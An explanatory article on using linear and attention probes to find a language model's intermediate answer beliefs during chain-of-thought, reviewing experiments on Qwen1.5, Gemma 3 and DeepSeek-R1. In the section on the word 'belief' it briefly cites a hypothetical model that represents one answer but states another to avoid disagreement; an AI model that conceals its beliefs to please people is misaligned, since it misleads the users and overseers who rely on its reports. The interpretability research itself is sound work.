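# Why intermediate beliefs in language models are hard to find with probes

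## What a probe reads and what counts as an intermediate belief

A language model that reasons before answering first writes a chain of thought, in which it works through the question, and then gives a final answer. Partway through the chain of thought, the model may already favour one answer. That answer, or the model's distribution over the possible answers, is its intermediate belief. Researchers look for intermediate beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. Some searches found almost nothing until the last few tokens of the chain of thought, while others recovered the answer near the start. Whether these results conflict depends on what a probe reads and what counts as finding a belief.

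### How a model writes, and what an activation is

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the question is about a cyclist who covers 12 km in 40 minutes and then 18 km in 50 minutes, and the options for the average speed are (A) 18, (B) 20 and (C) 22 km/h. The model processes the question, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks one, perhaps "The". It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. In this way it writes "The total distance is 30 km", then the total time, the division and the answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write the probability of a whole chain of thought C₁, C₂, C₃ … on a question Q as a product of these single steps:

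p(C₁, C₂, C₃ … | Q) = p(C₁ | Q) × p(C₂ | Q, C₁) × p(C₃ | Q, C₁, C₂) × …

A setting called temperature controls how the model picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, while at higher temperatures it picks randomly according to the tokens' probabilities. A prefix is the text up to any chosen token, including the question.

The model turns each token into a vector, which in large models is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The activation h(l, t) is the vector at token position t after layer l, so a 40-layer model produces 40,000 activations over a text of 1,000 tokens.

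Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. At position t, attention compares the vector there with the vectors at positions 1 to t, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention. It also moves only forwards. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, the vector at position t depends on nothing after t. An activation in the middle of a chain of thought therefore cannot hold the result of steps that the model has yet to write.

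Because of attention, the model also doesn't have to copy everything it has worked out into every new token's activation. When it writes the cyclist's division, attention can retrieve the 30 from where the model wrote it. The activation at one token may therefore lack information that the model can still use from a few dozen tokens back.

### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general set-up: an original model, the vectors it produces at layer l, and a second classifier that maps those vectors to some property of interest. In the search for intermediate beliefs the property is an answer. The simplest such classifier is the linear probe, which takes one token's activation h and computes a weighted sum of its entries for each answer option a:

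score(a) = wₐ · h + bₐ

q(a | h) = exp(score(a)) / (the sum of exp(score) over all options)

The softmax function in the second line turns the scores into probabilities. The probe learns only the weight vectors wₐ and the constants bₐ.

In a simplified example, the activation has only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the constants are zero. If the weights are (1, 1) for A, (1, −1) for B and (0, 1) for C, the scores are 1, 3 and −1. The probabilities are then about 0.12, 0.87 and 0.02, so the probe reads answer B.

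To find good weights, a researcher runs the model on many questions, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and labels each one, usually with the final answer the model went on to give. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, where the loss on each example is −log q(label). In the small example, the loss is 0.14 if the label is B and 2.14 if it is A, so a label of A would shift the weights strongly toward predicting A.

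A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so only its accuracy on held-out questions counts. The researcher has to split the data by question, because every token in a chain of thought carries the same label. If half the tokens from a question about a cyclist are in the training set, the probe can learn to label the other half by recognising the topic instead of detecting the belief.

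Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that number is high or low. The answer depends on the baseline. With three equally common answers, blind guessing gets 33.3%, the chance level. But if the model answers C to half of all questions, a probe that ignores the activation and always outputs C scores 50%, so a useful probe has to beat 50%. Small test sets also make accuracy harder to interpret. On 300 held-out questions, an accuracy of 38% is about 1.7 standard errors above a chance level of one third, and luck alone produces a result that good roughly one time in twenty. A researcher who tries 40 layers should expect one or two of them to look that good even with no signal present.

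### Three measurements of a belief

No instrument shows directly which answer a model favours at a given prefix. Researchers use three substitutes, and each rests on its own assumption.

Resampling takes a prefix, generates many new continuations from it, and counts their final answers. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the quantity that it estimates as

p(a | prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) × p(a | prefix, continuation)

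with the sum over every possible continuation. In one of their examples the answer 12 leads early in the chain of thought and then loses ground to 18, a switch that the final answer alone would hide. The estimate is noisy when continuations are few: with 16 of them, a true share of one half carries a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

Resampling relies on the assumption that the answer a model eventually reaches indicates which answer it favours now. This assumption can fail badly because resampling includes the work the model does after the current token. A competent model will reach 20 km/h from almost any continuation of "The", so the resampled distribution concentrates on B before the model has done any arithmetic.

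Forced answering cuts off the chain of thought at a chosen token and makes the model answer immediately. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines it as a function that appends a stop-and-answer instruction to the prefix and takes the model's most probable reply. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions and convert the model's scores for the letters A to D into probabilities, so a single cut gives a full distribution over the answers.

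The risk with forced answering is that the model works out its answer on the spot. Boppana and colleagues note that a forced answer can draw on the activations of all layers over all the earlier text, and that the model gets a few more passes through its layers in which to combine them. If the prefix ends with "30 km in 90 minutes", the model may do the division in those passes. The instruction can also cause the opposite error, because it interrupts the model with text the model would not have written itself, which may make it answer poorly. Forced answering shows how much the model can infer from the prefix when it is made to answer.

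A probe neither disturbs the run nor gives the model extra computation. Using one assumes that the answer is present at the chosen layer and token in a form the probe can detect, and that the same probe weights work for every question. Attention probes don't require the answer to be at a single token, because they pool the activations of many tokens. Training a probe on the final answer also assumes that the model favoured that answer all along.

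The three numbers can differ widely at the same prefix without contradicting each other. After "The total distance is 30 km", resampling could put 95% on B, forced answering 50% and a linear probe 35%. The model would then usually go on to answer B, but would choose it only half the time if forced to answer immediately, and its activations would contain little information about B that a weighted sum could extract.

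### Presence and ease of extraction

When a model runs at temperature zero, the activation at the last token of a prefix almost certainly determines the final answer in principle, even if a probe fails to find it there. Each next token is a fixed function of the text so far, so the prefix determines the rest of the chain of thought and the final answer. The activation, in turn, almost certainly determines the prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions about architecture and training, two different texts yield different last-token vectors with probability one. The paper also reports a search for exceptions in six language models, which compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none.

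With unlimited computing power, a reader could therefore reconstruct the text from a single activation at the end of the question, before the chain of thought begins, then run the model forward and report the final answer without error. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when probes fail, "it is not because the information is missing". But the theorem guarantees very little about how easily that information can be extracted. Their algorithm for recovering text needs the vectors at every position, and they leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last vector.

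Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had made a similar argument about BERT, an earlier language model, and labels such as "noun" and "verb". By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. If every sentence has its own vectors, the sentence can be recovered from them, so both hold the same information about the labels. Researchers would then learn nothing new by finding grammatical information in the vectors, because the sentence already contains it. Pimentel and colleagues proposed studying how easy the information is to extract instead, but admitted that they had no rigorous definition of ease.

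They also show that even a weak probe sets a lower bound on the information an activation carries about a label. The bound is the label's entropy (the uncertainty about it before seeing the activation) minus the probe's average loss. For example, three equally common answers have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so a probe with a held-out loss of 1.50 bits proves that the activation carries at least 0.08 bits about the final answer. At temperature zero, the activation carries all 1.58 bits, and the probe misses 1.50 of them.

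The missing definition came from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a stack of intercepted messages in code. In the classical theory the messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, yet someone who cannot break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of permitted readers and measure how much the best reader in that family gains from seeing the data:

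Iᵥ(h → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | h)

Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest average loss that any reader in V achieves when predicting the answer Y without the activation h, and Hᵥ(Y | h) is the lowest average loss with h. The formula gives the classical quantity if V contains every possible reader, and the most a linear probe could extract if V contains only linear probes.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can combine high total information with low usable information. For a linear probe, the usable information can even be zero. Suppose two entries of an activation are each +1 or −1 at random, and the final answer is A when they match and B when they differ. The two entries together determine the answer, but a linear probe trained on them ends with zero weights and assigns each answer a probability of one half. A reader that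 multiplies the two entries is right every time.

Unlike classical information, usable information can grow through computation, as when someone breaks the code. A chain of thought plausibly has the same effect. The question about the cyclist already determines the answer, but each written step may bring the answer closer to a form that a simple reader can use.

Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on the information present. This is right for measuring whether information is present, but not for finding beliefs, because a powerful enough probe could divide 30 km by 90 minutes itself, and its success would not show whether the model had done so. Belinkov reports a related result from Hewitt and Liang, who gave probes random labels that could be matched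 only by memorising them. Nonlinear probes did comparatively well on these labels, and linear probes did not. Another reason to limit probes to weighted sums is that each layer of the model starts by taking weighted sums of the same vector. However, a linear probe will miss an answer that the model stores nonlinearly.

Sampling above temperature zero also limits how accurately a probe can predict the final answer, because the answer then depends on random draws that no activation at the prefix can contain. If 60% of continuations from a prefix end in B, no method that reads only the prefix can predict the final answer correctly more than 60% of the time. A probe's accuracy on sampled runs means little without this limit for comparison.

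### The word "belief"

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs. The interpretability researcher Peter Hase describes the dispute in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, a podcast interview with Filan. On Daniel Dennett's view, a belief is just an informational state, and we can ascribe beliefs to animals and robots whenever beliefs and desires together explain their behaviour well. Hase and the philosopher Thomas Hofweber also require a belief to aim at truth. Carrying information is not enough on their view, since snow that holds a wolf's tracks carries information about the wolf, but nobody would say that the snow knows anything.

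Filan raised a second ambiguity in the same conversation. A model's belief could be whatever reliably controls its answers, or an underlying state that its answers sometimes conceal. For example, a model might represent Paris as the capital of Italy but say France to avoid disagreement.

In the search for intermediate beliefs, "belief" can simply mean the answer, or distribution over answers, that the model favours at a given prefix. Boppana and colleagues use the word in a similar sense when they track a model's "belief" through its reasoning. The favoured answer may be wrong, and the word implies neither awareness nor a concern for truth. An activation can carry a trace of the answer that no later computation uses. Belinkov stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation and does not establish whether the model relies on what the probe found. To test that, a researcher has to change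 the activation and see whether the answer changes.

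## Two searches that found almost nothing until the end

In April 2025 Baram Sosis published *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, an attempt to track a model's favoured answer through simple arithmetic. A later post on the online forum LessWrong repeated the attempt with a larger model and harder questions. Both searches used linear probes on single tokens, and the probes did little better than guessing until the chain of thought was nearly over.

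### Elementary maths with Qwen1.5

Sosis used five chat models from the Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None had the reinforcement learning that teaches newer "reasoning" models to write long chains of thought. The questions came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and Sosis cut each to three options. In one question, the model has to add 10 to 50, multiply the result by 100, divide by 50, and choose between 110, 120 and 210. In a typical chain of thought, the model computes 60, then 6,000, then 120, and answers B.

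| Model size | Correct without chain of thought | Correct with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 45.8% |
| 1.8B | 34.9% | 79.3% |
| 4B | 42.0% | 88.2% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 83.3% |
| 14B | 49.3% | 81.2% |

Guessing gets 33.3%, so the models needed the chain of thought. Scores fell slightly above 4B because of how the models handled arithmetic errors. When an error gave a number that was not among the options, the smaller models picked an option anyway, while the larger ones often answered "none of the above" and lost the point. The 0.5B model was strongly biased toward certain letters. Without a chain of thought, it chose C on 74% of the questions and never chose A. It was an outlier in most of the results.

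Sosis applied resampling, forced answering and probes to the same task. For resampling, each model first wrote a reference chain of thought at temperature zero, and Sosis then sampled ten new continuations from the end of each sentence at temperature 0.7. When the reference chain was right, almost all the continuations were right too, whichever sentence they started from, in every model except the smallest. When it was wrong, the larger models often recovered if restarted from an early sentence but mostly failed from a late one, as one would expect if the mistake happens somewhere in between.

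For forced answering, Sosis cut the reference chain after a sentence, added the words "The answer is" and recorded each model's probabilities for the three letters. Even 60 to 80% of the way through the chain, the models did barely better than at the start. They became confident only at the end, where the text usually already contains the number.

The probes read the middle layer, which had worked best in early trials, at every token of the chain. Their training label was the final answer. Sosis deleted the answer letter from the text but kept everything before it, including "The answer is". For most of the chain, the probe gave each option a probability of about one third. At the token where the model writes the value, 120 in the example, the probability of the correct option rose above 90%. It then fell, and rose again at "The answer is". Sosis does not count these peaks as predictions,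 because he thinks the probe is detecting the answer as the model writes it.

The probe's reading dropped between the two peaks, even though 120 was already in the text and the model could attend to it. A low reading at one token therefore doesn't mean that the model has no answer.

To put the three measurements on one scale, Sosis used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution X lies from a reference distribution P:

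KL(P ‖ X) = Σ P(a) × log₂(P(a) / X(a)), summed over the options a

The measure isn't symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Sosis made two comparisons:

distance from uniform: KL(X ‖ uniform) = log₂ 3 − H(X)

distance from the final answer: KL(final ‖ X) = −log₂ X(final answer)

H(X) is the entropy of X. The first distance is zero when X assigns each of the three options a probability of one third, and reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when X assigns all probability to one option. The second distance is zero when X assigns all probability to the answer the model went on to give.

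Suppose the model ends up answering A. A reading of 90% on A and 5% on each of the other two answers is 1.02 bits from uniform and 0.15 bits from the final answer. A reading of 36% on A and 32% on each of the others is practically uniform and 1.47 bits from the final answer. A reading of 90% on B and 5% on each of the others is also 1.02 bits from uniform, but 4.32 bits from the final answer. Both distances are needed because the distance from the final answer is very large for confident mistakes.

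Sosis averaged both distances over questions and steps. Except for the 0.5B model, the resampled distributions were far from uniform and close to the final answer, while the probe's were close to uniform and far from the final answer. Forced answering fell between the two in its distance from uniform, but it was nearly as far from the final answer as the probe, because the forced answer often differed from the one the chain eventually reached. With all three methods, the distributions moved away from uniform as the models grew.

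Resampling includes the arithmetic still to come, so the wide gap between its results and the probes' is weak evidence of hidden beliefs. Forced answering is a better comparison, and it revealed little that the probes could have missed. If a model can't give the answer when forced to halfway through its chain of thought, its activations probably don't contain the answer either. For the arithmetic questions, the most natural interpretation is that the model had not yet computed the answer. Sosis concluded that the written steps, at least here, faithfully reflect how the model reached its answers, but left open whether larger models or models with reasoning training would behave differently.

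Sosis also tried to improve the probes. Training them only on the end of the chain had no noticeable effect. Replacing the weighted sum with a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that can pick up nonlinear patterns, had little effect. Probes for the numerical value instead of the letter mostly failed, and a promising result from probes trained on the forced answers turned out to be mostly spurious.

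Sosis ran a brief test on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge on which a chain of thought barely improves accuracy. Given a partial chain, the models guessed their eventual answer more consistently than on arithmetic, yet the probes did worse and mostly failed even at the end of the chain. Sosis suspects that these chains seldom state the chosen option as plainly as an arithmetic chain states its number, but did not test this thoroughly. If the result holds up, unfinished arithmetic cannot explain the probes' failure here. Either the models worked out the answer only when Sosis interrupted them, or they already had it in a form or place that a linear probe on one token could not use.

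### Two-option questions with Gemma 3

The LessWrong post came from a 14-week mentorship in the Carreras con Impacto programme. Its author wanted a more capable model and questions that require several steps of reasoning, so they chose Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. For each of 500 questions, the author kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer. The correct answer came first in exactly half the questions, so guessing gets 50%.

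The author saved the activations of the last 100 tokens of each chain of thought, at every fourth layer from layer 3 to layer 59, and trained a ridge classifier for each layer. A ridge classifier is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

training loss = average error on the training examples + λ × Σ w²

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training questions. The author considered a strong penalty essential because there were 500 questions and about 5,000 numbers in each activation. The author divided the questions into three groups and tested on each group in turn after training on the other two. All 100 tokens of a question stayed in the same group.

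When the prompt asked Gemma to reason and then choose, probe accuracy stayed close to 50% until about 40 tokens before the end. It then rose slowly, reaching the model's own accuracy, a reported 86%, only in the last 10 tokens. The chains averaged 260 tokens, so the whole rise happened in roughly the last 15% of the text.

A second prompt asked Gemma to finish with the probability that answer A was correct. The probes found the answer earlier with this prompt, but its instructions told the model to decide on an answer, then state its confidence, and only then convert that confidence into a probability for A. The worked examples include the sentence "I believe Answer B is correct with 90% confidence", two sentences before the final figure. The author thinks this order of steps is the likely reason for the earlier signal. If so, the probes were detecting an answer that was already in the text,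 and the second prompt provides no further evidence of early beliefs.

Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The author argues that a probe reading a simple feature of the input would do best in the first layers, and one reading the upcoming word would do best in the last, so a peak in between suggests a weak internal representation of the answer. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can prepare its next word many layers before the last. To see what the probes had learned, the author compared their weights with the vectors the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. In the most accurate layers, the associated words looked random. The word "second" was strongly associated with answer B, but only in later layers. One of the prompts labels the two options "FIRST ANSWER" and "SECOND ANSWER", which explains the association.

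The author also tried nonlinear probes, which scored much lower. These compressed each activation with UMAP, a method designed to map long vectors to a few numbers while keeping neighbouring vectors together, and then applied a linear classifier or a set of decision trees. In its usual form, UMAP doesn't use labels for the property the researcher is looking for. If the topic of the question accounts for most of the differences between activations, the compressed version will preserve the topic and may lose the answer. These low scores therefore don't rule out an answer that the model stores nonlinearly.

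Two smaller models gave less clear results. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probes showed no visible pattern. The author used only 250 questions for this model, which widens the 95% range around a score of 50% from about ±4.4 percentage points to ±6.2. Qwen also answered only 73% of the questions correctly, and the author suggests the weakness may be in the model rather than the probes.

On Gemma-2-9B the probe's accuracy suddenly dropped at the last token. The author attributes this to the chains always ending in the same few closing symbols, which the model can write without any information about the answer. The answer was still there, though, because the accuracy returned when the author compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. That comparison amounts to a linear probe on the last layer with weights the model already has, so a weighted sum could find the answer at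 a token where the trained probe did not.

The post attributes its main result to the architecture. A token's vector passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning the model can complete before it has to write something. On a question with many steps, the model would write intermediate results in its chain of thought and compute the answer very late by attending to all of them. Before then, a rough guess at the answer might still help it predict the next word, and the author thinks this guess is the weak signal in the middle layers.

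The author proposed two follow-ups. One was to compare the probe with the model's stated confidence at the same point, obtained by cutting the chain short and asking the model, as in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues, 2025). If the model's own report were more accurate, the probe would be missing something the model can use. The other was to train a probe with attention, perhaps a fine-tuned copy of the same model, that uses the activations of the whole chain so far. It would need more data and take more compute to train, and it would not yield a single direction for steering the model. Boppana and colleagues have since tried versions of both on larger models, and their attention probes succeeded where single-token linear probes stayed near chance.

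### Gaps in the Gemma experiment

The late rise in accuracy may partly reflect how the author trained the probes. Each layer had one probe for all 100 positions, which works best if the answer lies in the same direction of the activation at every position. Suppose one entry of the activation is positive for A in the last ten tokens but negative for A fifty tokens earlier. Separate probes for the two positions could both read it correctly. A shared probe can give the entry only one weight, and training will favour the sign that works at the end, where the signal is strongest. If the early signal is in a different entry, the shared probe can give weight to both entries, but each adds noise at the positions where it carries no information. Separate probes would avoid these problems, but each would learn from only about 333 activations, one per training question.

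Positions are also counted backwards from the end, and the chains differ in length. Sixty tokens before the end, one chain may have barely started while another is checking its result. The analysis left out the first 160 tokens of an average chain, so it cannot rule out an early signal that later faded.

The author also tried several values of λ for each layer and reported the accuracy of the best one on the same questions used to choose it, which inflates the score. If a probe had no signal at all, the best of ten independent scores on 500 questions would average about 53%, though scores for neighbouring values of λ tend to be correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller. This bias can only raise the reported accuracy, so it can't explain the near-chance results, but it does make the first small rises above 50% less trustworthy. And because each layer had a single λ for all tokens,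 the best value would mostly suit the last few, where there was a lot of accuracy to gain, and could be a poor choice for a fainter signal earlier on.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, avoided this by choosing the penalty on a slice of the training questions, without using the test questions. They also planted a known answer signal in the activations and confirmed that their probe could detect it at a tenth of its full strength. The Gemma experiment had no such check, so we don't know how strong an answer signal its probes would have missed. In one of Han and colleagues' comparisons, a probe did not train reliably, and they did not treat this as evidence that the information was absent.

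The Gemma probes also had to predict the gold answers, which the model itself missed on about one question in seven. And "first answer" or "second answer" refers to a different thing on every question. Halfway through a question about the atmosphere, a model may favour nitrogen without having connected it to the letter B, and a probe for letters would then find nothing. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each activation with a vector for each candidate's name.

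### Six candidate explanations

Several explanations remain for the near-chance results, and more than one of them may be true of the same experiment:

1. The answer may lie across many tokens, so that no single activation holds enough of it for a linear probe.
2. The model may not form an answer until the last steps of the chain, in which case an earlier probe has nothing to find.
3. A stronger signal may mask the answer, above all the imminent mention, meaning the candidate the model is about to write next whether or not it will choose it.
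4. The answer may be present at each token but faint compared with everything else the activation carries.
5. A few hundred questions may be too few for a probe to learn which direction, among thousands, carries the answer.
6. The training label, whether gold answer or final answer, may differ from the answer the model favoured at the token in question.

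## The answer may be spread over many tokens

A linear probe on one token can miss an answer that the model can still retrieve through attention. This could happen in three ways. The model may store pieces of the answer at several tokens and combine them only when needed. It may store the whole answer at a few tokens whose positions vary between chains of thought. Or it may store the answer at every token, but in a direction that changes with position.

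### Pieces, places and directions

Halfway through the question about the cyclist, the total distance may be stored at one token and the total time at another. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a transformer that had learned to multiply. To write one digit of the result, the model needs the products of several pairs of digits. Its first layer stores these products at different earlier tokens, and its second layer attends to the relevant tokens when the model has to write the digit. Until then, probably no single token holds the digit, so a linear probe on one token could find at most a weak correlation with it, even if the probe were trained on more data.

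An answer stored whole at only a few tokens would cause a different kind of failure. Suppose the model stores the answer to a four-option question at one token in ten and nothing about it at the others. A perfect reader of single tokens would be right every time at the tokens that hold the answer and would have to guess at the rest:

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%

A linear probe trained on all tokens would probably do even worse, because in nine out of ten training examples the label is unrelated to the activation.

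In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas tested individual tokens with activation patching. They ran each question twice, once with a chain of thought and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then replaced the activation at the last prompt token of the direct run with one from the chain of thought and let the model continue. Averaged over 25 tasks, 17% of the chain-of-thought activations led to the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Nearly every question had some activations that worked and some that failed.

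This is consistent with the answer being present at some tokens and absent at others, but the percentages don't measure how many tokens hold it. A patch also counts as failed if the model writes no answer afterwards. When a patch works, the model may have finished the calculation after the patch, since it could write up to 400 more tokens. On questions with two possible answers, some patches succeed by luck.

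If the place of the answer varies, a probe should do better at a token that plays the same role in every text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports linear probes that predict the model's eventual answer just before the chain of thought begins. The paper measures them by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one answer above a random example of the other, so guessing gets 0.5. Across five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the best probes reached 0.81 to 1.00 on three of the four datasets. They reached 0.69 to 0.88 on the fourth, a test of logical deduction where a chain of thought helps most. So on easy questions, a linear probe can predict the answer from a single token.

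The best-understood example of a direction that changes with position comes from a board game. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The model doesn't store whether a disc is black or white. It stores whether the disc belongs to the current player, and the current player changes with every move. If +1 stands for "mine" and for "black", and −1 for "yours" and for "white", then at move t

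colour = owner × (−1)ᵗ⁺¹

A linear probe for colour would need opposite weights on odd and even moves, and the same problem may have affected the shared probes in the Gemma experiment. Linear probes for colour never got above 75% accuracy, while always guessing a square's most common contents gets 61.8%. Nonlinear probes reached nearly 99%. But when Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6%. They also added the "mine" and "yours" directions to the activations, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board, so the model uses this information.

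Something similar can happen in a large language model. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li et al., 2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After a user announced an "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers, the same direction ranked false answers above true ones. The researchers then fitted a direction that held up under the opposite-day prompt, but it also reversed during role-play conversations. It reversed only for questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, and stayed roughly stable for questions about basic science.

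These conversations were unusual, so they show only that such a reversal is possible. If it happened within a chain of thought, a probe trained on early positions would score below chance on later ones, and a single probe trained on all positions would score near chance throughout. Near-chance accuracy from the single probe could therefore mean either that the answer was reversed or that it was missing.

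### An exclusive-or across two tokens

An answer in pieces can defeat even a probe that reads all the right tokens. Suppose the model stores one bit, 0 or 1, at each of two tokens, and the answer is A if exactly one of the bits is 1. This function is called the exclusive-or of the two bits. All four combinations are equally common:

| Bit at token 1 | Bit at token 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B |
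| 0 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | B |

When the bit at token 1 is 0, the answer is A half the time, and the same is true when the bit is 1. A probe that reads only token 1 therefore gets 50% accuracy, however powerful it is, and so does a probe that reads only token 2.

Now let a linear reader see both bits, x₁ and x₂. It chooses A when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and B when it is negative. To be right about all four rows, it would need

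b < 0

w₂ + b > 0

w₁ + b > 0

w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no weights satisfy both. A linear reader can get at most three rows right, and ordinary training ends with zero weights and even odds, as it did with the two matching entries of a single activation. Averaging the two activations before applying a linear probe doesn't help, because this is the same sum with w₁ = w₂.

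A nonlinear reader can multiply the bits, so it can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. This expression equals 1 in the two rows where the answer is A and 0 in the other two, so the reader is right 100% of the time.

To test whether an answer is split across tokens, one can remove a token and retrain the probe. In the exclusive-or example, removing either token cuts the nonlinear reader's accuracy from 100% to 50%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies this test to probes that predict how a model will respond to a disturbance in its chain of thought. The probes read activations from before, at and after the disturbed point, and removing any one of the three lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 percentage points. The paper describes the signal as distributed across the neighbourhood, but such a small loss is more consistent with each position holding much the same information.

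### How an attention probe works

Attention probes get around the limit of one token by learning which tokens to read. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a simple version that Boppana and colleagues later applied to chains of thought. For a question with several options, it can be written as follows, where hₜ is the activation at token t in one chosen layer:

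match score: sₜ = q · hₜ

weight: αₜ = exp(sₜ) / (the sum of exp(s) over all tokens in the prefix)

pooled activation: z = Σ αₜhₜ

answer score: score(a) = vₐ · z + bₐ

The vector q determines how much each token counts. The probe turns the match scores into weights the same way the model's own attention does. It then takes the weighted average of the activations and classifies that average as a linear probe would classify a single activation. Training adjusts q, the vectors vₐ and the constants bₐ together.

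For example, three tokens might have activations (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) and (3, 2). The first number marks tokens worth reading, and the second measures the evidence for answer A. With q = (1, 0), the match scores are 0, 0 and 3, which give weights of about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.91. The pooled evidence for A is 1.82, close to the 2 at the third token. A plain average would give 0.67.

Boppana and colleagues cut each training response at a random point and trained their probes to predict the final answer from the activations up to that point. A probe trained only on complete responses could learn to rely on the last few tokens, where the model writes its answer, and would then have little information to use in a shorter text. After training, they applied the probes at every position, which gave a probability for each option throughout the response.

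The formulas also show what this kind of probe can't do. Because pooling is a weighted average, the answer score is itself a weighted average of scores for single tokens:

score(a) = Σ αₜ(vₐ · hₜ + bₐ)

An attention probe therefore applies the same linear probe, with vectors vₐ, to every token and weights each token's result. It works well when a few tokens hold the answer in a consistent direction, wherever those tokens are.

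A probe with one set of attention weights, called a head, can't solve the exclusive-or. The lead of A over B is a sum with one term for each token, divided by a positive number, and each term depends only on that token's own bit, so the contradiction from the four rows applies. Two heads are enough. One can attend to tokens with a 1 and the other to tokens with a 0, and the difference between their pooled values is 1 exactly when the bits differ.

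In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe attention probes with many heads and find that they have a weakness on long texts. They built their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmful part may be a small portion of a long prompt, and softmax pooling can dilute it. In the small example, the third token would keep 17% of the weight with 100 other tokens that have a match score of 0, and 0.2% with 10,000. Their alternative, MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring token for each head. Chains of thought can also run to thousands of tokens, so an attention probe may miss an answer that is clearly present at one of them.

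### The comparison on DeepSeek-R1

The main evidence that probes need to read many tokens comes from Boppana and colleagues. They studied DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They removed questions with known errors, which left 5,280, and used 528 of those for testing. They trained one probe per layer to predict the model's final answer. To score a probe, they averaged its accuracy over all positions in a response and then over all test questions.

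| Probe | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 32 | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on one token | 32 | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 25 | 28.24% |

The 88% accuracy is more impressive than it may look because it is an average over positions in the text. To reach it, a probe that started by guessing at random would have to be right every time after the first 16% of the text. A linear probe would average about 32% if it guessed for the first 91% of the text and was then always right. The real linear probe did slightly better than chance in the later layers and toward the very end of the text, much like the probes in the Gemma experiment.

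The attention probes worked from about layer 20 to layer 60 of DeepSeek-R1, with a sharp improvement at layer 20. In GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, they worked in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers. How early in the text the probes succeeded depended on question difficulty and model size.

Boppana and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. The best probe scored 67.77% on DeepSeek-R1 and 50.74% on GPT-OSS. Further training on 19 of the new questions raised these scores by only 0.01 and 0.21 percentage points. The probes had evidently learned something more general than the subjects and phrasing of MMLU-Redux, although the scores include positions near the end, where the text itself may reveal the answer.

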